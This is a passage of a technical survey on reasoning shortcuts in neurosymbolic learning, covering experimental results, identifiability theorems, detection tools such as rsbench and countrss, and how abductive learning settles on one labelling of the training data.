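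The table gives F1 scores in percent for outcomes and symbols on new images. The second task uses three pairs of digits, each labelled with its product. The third, BDD-OIA, uses frames from real driving, with 21 yes-or-no symbols and four possible actions. All the models read symbols separately, and none had symbol labels.

| Task | Method | Outcome F1 | Symbol F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
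| MNIST-EvenOdd | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Products of three pairs | DeepProbLog | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Products of three pairs | Semantic loss | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Products of three pairs | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

On MNIST-EvenOdd, the predicted symbols were far less accurate than random guesses, which would get about one digit in ten right. An error on one digit forces errors on others because the sums must still be correct. If the network reads every 4 as a 5, it has to read every 8 as a 7 to get 12 for 4 + 8, and then any other digit that appears with an 8 has to be wrong as well.

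Real driving scenes are hard to read even with labels, but that only partly explains DeepProbLog's symbol F1 of 39.4. A perception model that Marconato and colleagues trained directly on the symbol labels reached 60.3. When they combined that model with the same rules, however, its outcome F1 was only 64.8, compared with DeepProbLog's 71.4, so anyone choosing between the two by their driving decisions would have picked the one with worse symbols.

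These experiments did not include abductive learning. The closest measurements are the failed runs of He and colleagues on digit addition, which were probably not shortcuts in the strict sense. When the perception model is shared and the data include every pair of digits, only the intended map fits perfectly, so the network must have got stuck on a map that explained many of the sums but not all. The evidence that true shortcuts occur in abductive learning is therefore mostly theoretical.

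### When wrong symbols do harm

Many applications need only the correct outcome. If a car always drives under the same rules and in the same kinds of scene, a model that confuses pedestrians with red lights will brake as reliably as one that distinguishes them. Marconato and colleagues accept this in their overview and add that a shortcut does not make a system break its rules, since methods such as DeepProbLog and abductive learning derive the outcome from the predicted symbols, whatever those symbols actually represent.

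This reply is correct, but "the same kinds of scene" is a stricter condition than it sounds. The model that reads 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 4, 1, 3 and 6 gets both of its training sums right. But given a 5 and a 3, both of which it has seen before, it outputs 7 instead of 8. New combinations of familiar things can be enough to expose a shortcut, and they are common outside a laboratory. Only shortcuts that fit every combination, such as swapping pedestrians and red lights, cannot be exposed this way.

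Even a perception model that gives right answers from wrong symbols can become dangerous when the rules change. Suppose engineers take the perception model from the car and install it in an ambulance, whose rules allow it to cross a red light in an emergency if there is no pedestrian. The model labels a person on the road as a red light, so in an emergency the ambulance would drive on. Neither the new rules nor the reasoning program contains an error, and the perception model behaves as it did in the car, where it passed every test.

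Reusing symbols in this way is one of the main reasons to build a neurosymbolic system. Changing the arithmetic task from sums to products would cause a similar failure, since the model above would read 2 × 3 as 4 × 1. More training may not fix the symbols. If the engineers add a symbol for stop signs and a rule that the car must stop at them, the network can fit the new examples by reading stop signs as red lights too.

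Wrong symbols also produce misleading explanations. When the car brakes for a pedestrian, the system outputs a red light as the reason. There was no red light, but a passenger may well trust the explanation because the decision is correct and the reasoning is valid. An engineer trying to find out why the car braked will look for the fault in the wrong place.

Formal verification, which uses logic to prove that a system has some property, has the same problem. A proof about pedestrians has to define "pedestrian", and since nobody can write that definition in terms of pixels, neurosymbolic verification uses the output of a trained network. An engineer could validly prove from the rules that the ambulance never drives on while the symbol "pedestrian" is true. But if the network reads people as red lights, the symbol is false when a person is standing in the road, so the proof doesn't guarantee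 that the ambulance will stop for them.

### Finding out whether a model has a shortcut

Outcome accuracy cannot reveal a shortcut on data like the training data, so the most reliable test is to compare the predicted symbols with the true ones. This requires some symbol labels, but far fewer than training on them would. Average scores can still obscure a serious error. In the experiment with products, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks had symbol F1 scores of 76 and 78, but with both methods, the models got one of the digits wrong every time.

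A confusion matrix shows such errors. It has a row for each true symbol and a column for each predicted one, and each cell counts how often the network predicted the column's symbol when the row's symbol was correct. A perfect model has nonzero entries only on the diagonal. In the driving experiments, the matrices for some actions had nearly all their entries in one column, so the network was predicting the same symbol for scenes with different true symbols.

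The measure for this is called collapse. If the matrix has $m$ columns and the network uses $p$ of them, then

$$\text{collapse} = 1 - \frac{p}{m} .$$

The simple driving task has four combinations of pedestrian and red light. A model that reports "red light, no pedestrian" for every hazard uses only two of them, so its collapse is 0.5. A model that swaps the two symbols uses all four, so its collapse is 0, the same as for a perfect model. The measure can therefore detect some shortcuts but cannot rule out the rest. It also counts a combination as used after a single stray prediction, so noise can hide a collapse.

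Without symbol labels, one can train several models from different random starting points and check whether their predicted symbols agree. If a task has many shortcuts, the models will probably learn different ones, but if it has none, all models that fit the task perfectly must predict the same symbols. To measure disagreement, Marconato and colleagues average the models' probabilities and take the entropy of the result, which is zero if every model assigns probability 1 to the same answer. If one model assigns probability 1 to an image showing a pedestrian and another does the same for a red light, the average is 1/2 for each, and the entropy is $\log 2$, about 0.69.

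Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement. With "exclusive or" on two bits and a shared perception model, the only maps that fit are the intended one and the flip, which swaps 0 and 1. If training were equally likely to end on either, three models would agree a quarter of the time, and half of those agreements would be on the flip. If training were more likely to end on the flip, even a hundred models might agree on it.

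You can also look for shortcuts before training, since the formula for $N$ depends on the task and the type of network but not on a trained model. Checking every map by hand is impractical because $k$ yes-or-no symbols have $2^k$ combinations, with $(2^k)^{2^k}$ maps between them. That is 256 maps for two symbols and about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for four.

The program countrss uses a logic solver to count the maps that fit the training data. It is part of rsbench, which Bortolotti and colleagues released in 2024 as a collection of tasks and measures for studying reasoning shortcuts. The program represents each map as a table of zeros and ones, with true symbols as rows and predicted symbols as columns. It then writes a logical formula that is true of a table exactly when the map preserves every outcome in training, so each solution to the formula is one map that fits. For tasks of realistic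 size, the solver estimates the number of solutions, with a guarantee that the estimate is probably close. The program assumes that the network processes each symbol separately, because otherwise the formula would be far too large for current solvers.

Takemura and colleagues ask the simpler question of whether a task has any shortcuts at all. They describe the task to a solver for answer set programming, a form of logic programming suited to search problems, forbid the intended map, and have the solver search for another. If it finds none, the task has no shortcuts. Deciding this is coNP-complete in general, so a shortcut is quick to check once found, but proving that none exist may require an enormous search. On eight tasks from rsbench, the solver needed about half a second or less, with the search capped at 10,000 maps.

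| Task | Items to name | Shortcuts | Shortcuts that give every item its own name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Exclusive or" on handwritten bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sums of the digits 0 to 4, four pairs only | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Equations with handwritten digits | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Properties of rendered 3D objects | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |
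| Driving, real scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Driving, simulated scenes | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |

The training sums in the second row are 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. It can then read 2, 3 and 4 correctly, or as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Both shortcuts give two different digits the same label, so requiring a different label for each digit rules them out.

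The figures for the last four tasks are less certain. Takemura and colleagues used two to eight artificial examples for each task instead of the full training set, and they simplified the coloured-shapes task. More examples can only remove shortcuts, so a model trained on all the driving scenes may have fewer than the table lists. But the simple rule about pedestrians and red lights has 26 shortcuts even when every combination occurs, so more footage would not remove them.

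## When correct symbols are guaranteed

Outcome labels cannot distinguish between two sets of symbols that lead to the same outcome, so guaranteeing correct symbols requires extra assumptions about the network, the rules or how the training examples arise.

### What a perfect fit guarantees

Marconato and colleagues set out the negative result, assuming that the outcome labels follow from the true symbols through the rules, that data is unlimited, and that the network can represent any function from inputs to probabilities over symbols. Under these assumptions, a model has the highest possible likelihood exactly when it gives the right outcome probabilities for every input that occurs.

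The proof constructs an alternative $f$ to the intended mapping $f^*$. It uses two sets of symbols with the same outcome, such as "only a pedestrian" and "only a red light". Wherever $f^*$ outputs "only a pedestrian", $f$ outputs "only a red light", and the two mappings agree everywhere else. The rules give the same outcomes for both mappings, so $f$ and $f^*$ have the same likelihood on any amount of data, which means the symbols are not identifiable.

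He and Li (2025) point out in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* that a single example is enough for this. A network flexible enough to memorise images could read one particular 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, as long as those two images appear in no other example. Both proofs show only that wrong models with a perfect fit exist, not that training would produce one. Real networks tend to treat similar images alike, which rules out many of these wrong models.

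Yang and colleagues (2024) derived a bound on symbol error that depends on "knowledge complexity", a measure of how tightly the rules restrict the symbols. Unless this complexity is at its maximum, a model can have zero outcome error with no limit on its symbol error. By the construction above, correct symbols are guaranteed for an unrestricted network only if the rules leave one candidate for every outcome. The rules of digit addition leave more than one candidate for most sums.

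It is much easier to guarantee that symbols obey the rules than that they are correct. He and Li proved that any model that minimises DeepProbLog's loss, or the loss of abductive learning, also minimises the share of examples in which its symbols fail to entail the outcome label. The intended mapping brings both losses to zero, their lowest possible value, so a minimiser must also reach zero, which it can do only by putting all its probability on candidates. On new inputs, the predicted outcome always follows from the predicted symbols, even if the network is untrained and most of the symbols are wrong.

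### When only one map fits

Bortolotti and colleagues proved that a network learns the correct symbols if each input shows its symbols unambiguously, the rules give one outcome for each set of symbols, and the count of shortcuts is zero. That count covers only networks that are certain of their symbols. To extend the guarantee to uncertain networks, they add a condition on the reasoning layer, called extremality.

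Write $\beta(p)_y$ for the probability that the reasoning layer gives to outcome $y$ when the network's probabilities over symbols are $p$. Let $c$ and $c'$ be two sets of symbols with different outcomes, and let $\lambda$ be any number between 0 and 1. Extremality requires that

$$\max_y \beta\big(\lambda c + (1-\lambda) c'\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big( \max_y \beta(c)_y ,\; \max_y \beta(c')_y \Big),$$

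where $\lambda c + (1-\lambda)c'$ means probability $\lambda$ on $c$ and the rest on $c'$. In words, hedging between symbols with different outcomes has to make the outcome less certain. DeepProbLog meets the condition. If a network is split evenly between the digits 0 and 1 and the digits 0 and 2, the sums 1 and 2 each get probability 0.5.

Some kinds of fuzzy logic fail it. Suppose the truth of "$A$ or $B$" is $\min(1, a+b)$, and the network is split evenly between "pedestrian and red light" and "neither". Each hazard then has truth 0.5, so "stop" has truth 1. The network could stay undecided without penalty in every scene that requires a stop.

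The inequality has to be strict, as Marconato and colleagues write it. Bortolotti and colleagues used "less than or equal to", but when the rules determine the outcome with certainty from symbols that are themselves certain, the right-hand side is 1 and every reasoning layer satisfies the inequality.

Under these assumptions, every model with the highest possible likelihood has the correct symbols. The proof averages the network's outputs over all inputs that share the same true symbols, which gives a mixture of deterministic maps from true symbols to predicted symbols. If any map in the mixture led to a wrong outcome in training, extremality would make the probability of the right outcome less than 1, and the likelihood would fall short of its maximum. Every map in the mixture must therefore fit the training data. Only the intended map does, so the average puts all its probability on the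 true symbols. This is possible only if the network does the same for almost every input.

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so it does not cover a model that gets 99% of outcomes right. It also requires a shortcut count of zero, which few tasks have when the network is unrestricted. Bortolotti and colleagues had the network read each digit separately, which reduces the count for digit addition to zero. DeepProbLog then reached a symbol F1 of 99%. When the label recorded only whether the sum was odd, DeepProbLog's symbol F1 was 43%, although its outcome F1 was 99%.

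The theorem also covers systems that learn their rules, but with a looser definition of "correct". The symbols may be a renamed or reordered version of the true ones if the learned rules undo the change. For example, a system that swaps "up" and "down" for the switches is correct if its rule for the lamp swaps them too. Someone still has to match the symbols to their names.

### When one network reads every symbol

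For a shared perception model, Wang and colleagues proved a guarantee that also covers models with some wrong outcomes. They assume that the rules are known, that some network of the chosen type gets every outcome right, and that the $m$ images in each example come independently from the same source. The rules have to separate rows of equal symbols:

$$g(a, a, \dots, a) \neq g(b, b, \dots, b) \quad \text{whenever } a \neq b,$$

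where $g$ gives the outcome. Let $R_{\text{sym}}$ be the symbol error, the share of symbols that the network misreads, and $R_{\text{out}}$ the outcome error. Then, as the outcome error approaches zero,

$$R_{\text{sym}} = O\big( R_{\text{out}}^{1/m} \big).$$

We can see why by following one kind of mistake. Suppose images of an $a$ that the network reads as a $b$ make up a share $p_{ab}$ of all images. Because the draws are independent, an example consists entirely of such images with probability $p_{ab}^m$. The network reads it as a row of $b$s, and the outcome is wrong. With $N$ possible symbols there are $N(N-1)$ kinds of mistake, and adding them up gives

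$$R_{\text{out}} \;\ge\; \sum_{a \neq b} p_{ab}^{\,m} \;\ge\; \frac{R_{\text{sym}}^{\,m}}{\big(N(N-1)\big)^{m-1}} .$$

For two digits, this means $R_{\text{sym}} \le \sqrt{90 \, R_{\text{out}}}$. The bound is weak because it allows a model with 99% outcome accuracy to misread up to 95% of its digits, and one with 99.99% to misread up to 9.5%.

Digit addition has a second helpful property, which is that changing one digit always changes the sum. Every example with exactly one misread digit therefore has a wrong sum, so

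$$2 R_{\text{sym}} (1 - R_{\text{sym}}) \le R_{\text{out}} .$$

If the outcome error is 1%, the symbol error must be either below about 0.5% or above about 99.5%. The earlier bound rules out a symbol error above 95%, so an outcome accuracy of 99% guarantees a symbol accuracy of about 99.5%. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that, when the rules pass both tests, the symbol error is at most proportional to the outcome error.

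Exclusive-or on two bits fails the test of equal symbols, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give 0. It passes the test of single changes, so the inequality above still applies, but the symbol error can be on the branch near 100%. A model that flips every bit, for example, has an outcome error of zero and a symbol error of 100%.

| Rule, with one network for all symbols | Do rows of equal symbols differ in outcome? | Does changing one symbol always change the outcome? | Guarantee |
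|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | Yes | Yes | Symbol error at most proportional to outcome error |
| Product of two digits | Yes | No: 0 × 1 = 0 × 2 | Symbol error at most proportional to the square root |
| "Exclusive or" of two bits | No | Yes | None |
| "Exclusive or" of three bits | Yes | Yes | Symbol error at most proportional to outcome error |
| Last digit of a sum of two digits | No: 0 + 0 and 5 + 5 | Yes | None |
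| Whether a sum of two digits is odd | No | No | None |

The difference also affects how many examples the proofs require. For a symbol error of $\varepsilon$, the main factor in that number is $N^{2m-2}/\varepsilon^m$ if the rules pass only the test of equal symbols, and $1/\varepsilon$ if they pass both tests. With two digits and an error of 1%, the first factor is 1,000,000 and the second is 100.

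Addition passes both tests, but a training set with only the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5 has 59 shortcuts because it breaks the sampling assumption. In that set every 4 comes with a 5, so a wrong reading of the 5 can always offset a wrong reading of the 4. If the four digits appeared independently and equally often, one pair in 16 would be two 5s, which would determine the reading of a 5. MNIST-EvenOdd breaks the assumption in the same way, because it leaves out most pairs of digits.

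Real scenes often violate the independence assumption too, because the things in them are correlated. For example, pedestrians tend to cross when the light is red for cars. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average error over all images, so a model with 99.5% symbol accuracy could still be wrong every time on a symbol that makes up 0.3% of the images.

Many tasks use separate networks for different kinds of symbol. Wang and colleagues extend their result to these tasks with a stricter test, in which changing all symbols of one kind must change the outcome while the other kinds stay fixed. Suppose one network reads two digits from 1 to 9 and another reads the sign between them (+ or ×). This task fails the test because 2 + 2 = 2 × 2, but it passes if the digits run from 3 to 9. The driving rule also fails, because adding a pedestrian when the light is red does not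 change the outcome.

When separate networks read the images, Wang and colleagues also have to assume that no network is completely wrong. If the first image always showed a 1 and the second always showed a 7, two networks could read them as 7 and 1 and still get every sum right. A small set of labelled images is usually enough to show that a network is not completely wrong.

They prove a similar result for rules that are only partly known, such as a weighted sum of two digits with unknown weights. The result requires that no candidate rule can hide a confusion between two symbols, and that the network reads every symbol correctly at least some of the time. In their experiment, with weights from 1 to 5 and no labelled digits, NeuroLog reached 97% symbol accuracy and DeepProbLog 96% after training on 4,000 examples. Abductive learning trained on 10,000 examples and reached 9%, no better than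 guessing. The theorem applies to any model that fits the data well, but it does not guarantee that a particular training method will find one.

### When the names have one solution

The test of equal symbols makes sense only if a row of equal symbols is a possible input. He and Li object that such a row is often impossible. In the equation task of Dai and colleagues, for instance, a row of five plus signs is not an equation.

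A strong assumption about the network can replace the test. The network must give two images the same symbol exactly when they show the same thing. Training on unlabelled images can bring a network close to this. Under this assumption, the images fall into $L$ groups, one for each symbol, and only which symbol each group stands for is unknown. Each training example narrows the possibilities. For example, if the digits in an image from group A and an image from group B add up to 9, the digits that A and B stand for must add up to 9.

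Finding names that satisfy all these restrictions is a constraint satisfaction problem, like a Sudoku. He and Li call it the task's derived constraint satisfaction problem, and prove that the task is learnable if and only if this problem has exactly one solution. In that case, only the correct names remain once every possible combination of symbols has appeared in training. If there is more than one solution, they all fit every example, so more data doesn't help to choose between them.

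The number of examples follows from the chance of missing a combination. If there are $B$ combinations and each has a probability of at least $\kappa$, the chance that $n$ examples leave one out is at most $B(1-\kappa)^n \le B e^{-\kappa n}$. The expected symbol error is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ once

$$n > \frac{1}{\kappa} \ln \frac{B}{\varepsilon} .$$

For two digits and an error of 1%, this comes to about 920 pairs. For two four-digit numbers, it comes to about 2.3 billion examples, yet He and Li trained successfully on about 30,000. The formula requires every combination to appear, but a small fraction of them is usually enough to determine the names.

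When the names have several solutions, He and Li show that the average symbol error over all models that fit is at most $d/L$, where $d$ is the number of groups, out of $L$, whose names differ between solutions. Suppose the outcome label is the remainder when the sum of two digits is divided by 9. The digits 0 and 9 are then interchangeable and the other eight are fixed, so the bound is 20%. The only two solutions are the correct one and the swap, so the average error is 10% if all digits are equally common. The proof of the bound also assumes equal frequency. If half the images showed a 0 or a 9, the swap would cause an error of 50%.

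The bound can also be uninformative. If the label is the last digit of the sum, adding 5 to every digit (and dropping any tens) changes each sum by a multiple of 10, so the label stays the same. This shifted naming and the correct one are the only two solutions, and they disagree on all ten digits. The bound is then 100%, though a model that fits the labels has either every digit right or every digit wrong.

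Takemura and colleagues offer a quick test for whether the names are unique. If two names in a naming that fits can be swapped without breaking any rule, the task has a shortcut. Suppose four images show the digits 0 to 3, and the only labels are that the 0 and the 3 add up to 3 and that the 1 and the 2 do as well. Swapping the names 1 and 2 keeps both sums correct, so the task fails the test.

A task can pass this test and still have shortcuts. Takemura and colleagues give the example of three images labelled 0, 1 and 2, where the rules require only that each number follows the one before, with 0 after 2. The readings 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy the rules. Swapping any two names breaks the rules because it reverses the order. A network that had to learn the three lights of a traffic signal only from their order could make the same mistake and call each light by the name of the next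 one.

Guaranteeing correct symbols requires a solver to search exhaustively for other names that fit. Takemura and colleagues proved that this procedure reports a task as free of shortcuts if and only if no other one-to-one naming fits. Before searching, it checks that the intended names satisfy the rules, which can catch an error in the knowledge base. A certificate based on a few examples stays valid when more are added.

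The certificate applies only to networks that give each symbol a different name. For example, the task with four sums of the digits 0 to 4 has a certificate, even though two shortcuts there give different digits the same name. He and Li exclude such shortcuts by assumption, so both results depend on how well the network groups the images before it learns their names. *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning* proves that training can still settle on wrong symbols even when only the true ones fit.

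### Guarantees for abductive learning

Abductive learning trains on labels it has chosen itself, so a guarantee must account for that choice. In *Deciphering Raw Data in Neuro-Symbolic Learning with Provable Guarantees*, Tao, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied random selection among candidate labels. According to He and Li, the result shows that in some settings random selection still gives a consistent training objective, meaning one that leads to the right answer with enough data.

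A calculation for digit addition shows how this is possible. Suppose all pairs of digits are equally common and the system picks at random, with equal probability, among the pairs that give the correct sum. An image of a 0 is then labeled 0 about 29% of the time, 1 about 19%, and so on down to 9 at 1%. An image of a 4 is labeled 4 about 13.9% of the time, 3 about 12.2% and 5 about 11.9%. The true digit is always the most frequent label because it is possible in every example, while the sum sometimes rules out each of the other digits. Although most of the labels are wrong, a network trained on enough of them will give the true digit the highest probability.

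With exclusive-or on two bits, the same procedure labels every image 0 or 1 equally often, so the network learns nothing. The calculation also depends on the choice of labels being random. In an ordinary abductive system, the network's current predictions influence the labels, so the percentages change as the network trains.

Wang and colleagues also give a bound for the more usual choice of training on the $k$ most probable candidates, where $k = 1$ corresponds to abductive learning that picks the candidate with the highest confidence. If the rules pass both of their tests, the symbol error is at most about $k + 1$ times the training loss, plus terms that shrink as the data grow. In digit addition with one candidate, an average loss of 0.01 would limit the symbol error to about 2%, given enough data. The bound is useful only once the loss is low, and a system that picks the wrong candidates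 early on may never reach a low loss.

Yang and colleagues proved that abductive learning has a lower shortcut risk than standard neurosymbolic methods if it uses a suitable distance function to compare candidates with the network's readings. This lower risk can still be substantial.

Exclusive-or shows how much the distance function can contribute. Suppose a network reads 90% of bits correctly and its errors are independent. In 18% of pairs, exactly one bit is wrong, and the outcome label reveals the error but not which bit is wrong. Changing either bit makes the pair match the outcome label. If the distance function ranks the two changes equally, the system corrects half of these pairs and makes both bits wrong in the other half, so 90% of the revised bit labels are right, the same as before. If the function uses the network's confidence and identifies the wrong bit four times in five,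 about 95% are right.

The improvement depends on the network's initial readings. If the network starts out swapping 0 and 1 and reads only 10% of bits correctly, its few correct readings have the lowest confidence. The same distance function then treats those readings as the errors, and the share of wrong labels rises from 90% to about 95%, even though every pair of revised labels obeys the rule.

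## How training settles on one set of symbols

In the exclusive-or example, the network's first readings determined whether abduction repaired the labels or made them worse. A solver like the one Takemura and colleagues use can list the names that fit a task, but it doesn't show which of them training will reach. Gao and Jiang (2026) studied this question mathematically in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*. They define an explanation as a labelling of the whole training set that satisfies every rule and outcome label.

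### How a small lead grows

Suppose that of two photographs, one shows a cat and the other a bird, and the outcome label says only that there is one cat. Two explanations fit, "cat, bird" and "bird, cat". An untrained network gives the first photograph a 60% probability of being a cat and the second 50%. Gao and Jiang analyse the form of abductive learning that weights all the candidates, so the weights of the two explanations, 0.6 and 0.4, become the new targets. If every round of training moved the network all the way to its targets, the first rounds would go like this:

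| Round | First photo is a cat | Second photo is a cat | Probability of exactly one cat | Weight of "cat, bird" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.96 |

A small lead on one photograph, which may be due to chance, grows into near certainty. The numbers would be the same if the cat were in the second photograph.

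For $N$ images, let $C$ be the set of explanations and $P_i(c_i)$ the probability that the network gives to label $c_i$ for image $i$. The probability that the predictions satisfy all the constraints is

$$E = \sum_{c \in C} \prod_{i=1}^{N} P_i(c_i).$$

Each explanation's weight is its share of $E$. Let $s_i$ be the predicted probability that image $i$ shows a cat, $u_i = \log\frac{s_i}{1-s_i}$ the score behind it, and $t_i$ the total weight of the explanations that call it a cat. One training step is then

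$$u \leftarrow u + \eta \, G \, r, \qquad r_i = 2\,(t_i - s_i).$$

The matrix $G$ describes how a correction to one image spreads to the others. This spread depends on the images' features and on the optimiser. The vector $r$ is the gradient of $2 \log E$, so a small enough step always raises $E$. These formulas do not include the true labels.

*Towards Unbiased Exploration in Partial Label Learning* (Zombori, Rissaki and colleagues, 2023) had already proved a simpler result of this kind. It considers one input with several acceptable labels and uses the loss $-\log$ of their total probability, which is DeepProbLog's loss for a single symbol. The gradient pushes hardest on whichever acceptable label is already most probable, so that label ends up with all the probability. *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI* (2025) points out that this label is typically ahead only because of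 random initialisation, and that the proof covers only a single-layer network.

### Rivals that differ in one label

Some explanations attract the network more reliably than others. Gao and Jiang call an explanation $c$ locally stable if training that starts close enough to it stays close and converges to it. They proved that this holds, for small enough steps, exactly when every rival explanation differs from $c$ in at least two labels:

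$$d(c, c') \ge 2 \quad \text{for every other } c' \in C,$$

where $d$ counts the labels that differ.

In the example with two photographs, the two explanations differ in both labels. Once the network is 99% sure of each label in "cat, bird", the other explanation requires it to be wrong about both, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01. An error in only one label is far more likely, but the resulting pair breaks the rule, so abduction discards it. The training target for each label therefore rises to 99.99%, which pushes the network further toward "cat, bird", whether or not those labels are true.

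With the driving rule, by contrast, training on a scene can leave the network's prediction unchanged. If the network is certain of a red light and gives a pedestrian a probability of 0.3, the explanations with and without a pedestrian get weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so the target for the pedestrian is also 0.3. The network's answer about the pedestrian therefore depends on where it started and on what it learns from other scenes.

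Xin Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found errors of this sort in trained digit classifiers. Ten networks learned from the sums of two digits and ten from the products, with no digit labels. Xu then tested them on new pairs and counted the cases where a network misread the pair but still got the right sum or product. There were none in 20,000 tests on sums and 94 in 20,000 on products, and in all 94 the true product was 0. For example, a network might read 0 and 1 as 0 and 3. A product of 0 is the only outcome in either task that can stay the same when a single digit changes. Once a network assigns a high probability to one digit being 0, the loss barely depends on how it reads the other.

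Xu had also used symmetry to mark outcomes where such errors might occur. A sum of 2 has the candidates (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1). Exchanging the names 0 and 2 turns (0, 2) into (2, 0), but no renaming that applies to both images turns either pair into (1, 1). Thirteen outcomes were ambiguous by this test, but 12 of them produced no errors. The same pattern held with a separate network for each image. When Xu changed the multiplication rule so that 7 behaved like 0, all 33 errors moved to 7.

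Errors that preserve the product are concentrated at 0 mostly because of arithmetic, so this pattern is weak evidence about training. If a network's mistakes on the two digits were independent, 99.9% of these errors would still occur when the product is 0, because every other product requires two matching mistakes. Training may affect the number of these errors, since the networks made an average of 9.4 each, compared with the 6.2 expected from independent mistakes.

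At temperature $\tau$, an explanation is stable when every rival differs from it in more than $\tau$ labels. At the temperature of 0.3 that He and colleagues used, every explanation in this binary model would be stable. Sharpening the weights can therefore make a network settle on one explanation even where one label could take either value.

When the nearest rivals differ from an explanation in exactly $\tau$ labels, its stability depends on which labels those are. Gao and Jiang give an example with four labels, $\tau = 2$ and two rivals, each with 64% of the explanation's prior weight. The explanation is stable if one rival differs in labels 1 and 2 and the other in labels 3 and 4. It is unstable if the second rival differs in labels 1 and 3 instead, because doubt about label 1 then supports both rivals.

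### One starting point, several destinations

Several explanations can be stable at once, and the matrix $G$ then helps determine which one training reaches. Its eigenvalues are the speeds at which the network learns in different directions. Gao and Jiang proved that changing which direction has which speed can change the explanation reached, even when the data, starting point and set of speeds stay the same.

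The smallest example has four labels in two pairs. The possible explanations are "all correct", "first pair wrong" and "second pair wrong". At the start, the network gives the correct label of every image a probability of 0.31. If both pairs learn at the same speed, their probabilities pass 50% together and the network learns all four labels correctly. If the first pair learns at a sixth of the speed of the second, the second pair becomes correct first, which nearly eliminates "second pair wrong". The first pair is still below 50%, so "first pair wrong" gets more weight than "all correct". The targets for the first pair then reverse and push it back towards the wrong labels. The theorem extends this to any number of pairs, and small changes to the starting point or to $G$ do not change the labels that training settles on.

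To test this on photographs, they took 24 pictures of birds and cats from CIFAR-10 and divided them into six bags of four. The only labels were the numbers of cats in the bags: 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 3. A bag with one or three cats has four possible labellings and a bag with two has six, so the number of explanations is

$$(4 \times 6 \times 4)^2 = 9{,}216 .$$

A fixed, pretrained network supplied the features, and training changed only a final linear layer. The 96 runs combined six sets of pictures, four random starting points for each set and four matrices with the same eigenvalues. All 96 runs fitted every count with high confidence, but 93 gave at least one picture the wrong label. From each starting point, the four matrices led to four different labellings, and pairs of these differed on a median of 10 of the 24 pictures. On new pictures, the networks identified the animal correctly only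 57% of the time on average, little better than guessing.

Gao and Jiang designed the four matrices, so these figures are better evidence of what can happen than of what usually happens. A scaled version of ordinary gradient descent got a median of 85% of the training labels right, but none of its 24 runs fitted the counts confidently within the 8,000 steps allowed.

### Lock-in above one half

Changing $G$ later in training can still redirect the network, but only up to a point. Gao and Jiang proved that if all explanations differ from one another in at least two labels, and

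$$E > \tfrac{1}{2},$$

then the network's current labels form one of the explanations, and no later change to $G$ within certain bounds can alter any of them. The step size has to satisfy $\eta \, \lambda_{\max} (N+1) < 4$, where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue that $G$ may have.

The threshold comes from what happens when a label changes. Fix image $i$ as a cat, and let $A$ be the probability that the labels of the other images complete an explanation. Let $B$ be the same probability with image $i$ fixed as a bird. Then

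$$E = s_i A + (1 - s_i) B .$$

No labelling of the other images can complete both, since that would give two explanations differing only in label $i$. Therefore $A + B \le 1$. To change the label, $s_i$ has to pass through 1/2, and at that moment

$$E = \frac{A + B}{2} \le \frac{1}{2} .$$

Training only ever raises $E$, and the limit on the step size keeps $E$ from dipping partway through a step. A network with $E$ above one half therefore can't cross a tie like the one in the first row of the table above, where the second photograph is at 0.50 and $E$ is exactly 0.50.

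No threshold below one half would work, because for any such number Gao and Jiang construct a network whose $E$ is above it but whose next step still replaces one explanation with another. Two of the network's labels are so close to 50% that correcting a third label pushes both across that mark together, and $E$ rises as they cross.

A high weight for the leading explanation doesn't guarantee lock-in either. In another of the paper's six-label examples, one explanation has 90% of the weight but $E$ is only 4%, because the network's predictions are still uncertain for four labels on which both explanations agree. From this state, training with one matrix leads to the favoured explanation, while training with another that has the same eigenvalues leads to its rival.

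$E$ covers the whole training set, so lock-in requires high confidence in each part of it. With six separate bags, $E$ passes one half when the probability of the right count averages about 89% per bag. With 256 bags, that average must reach about 99.7%.

In the 96 runs with 24 pictures, lock-in came after a median of 65% of the updates needed for a confident fit. At lock-in, Gao and Jiang tried three changes to each run. One substituted a matrix that had led to a different explanation from the same start, and the other two slowed learning on the least certain label. None of the 288 attempts altered a label, so the errors in 93 runs remained. The theorem already implies this result, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software matched the mathematics.

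A second search found that every run had a point, after its last label change, when a permitted change to $G$ could still have flipped a label. This point came a median of 240 updates before lock-in. Labels that have stopped changing may therefore still be open to correction.

### Ordinary optimisers

The theorems assume fixed features, symbols with two values, exact weights for all explanations, and updates on the whole training set at once. The argument about ties also holds for symbols with more than two values, but the rest of the proof may not. Most abductive systems train the whole network on small batches with a standard optimiser.

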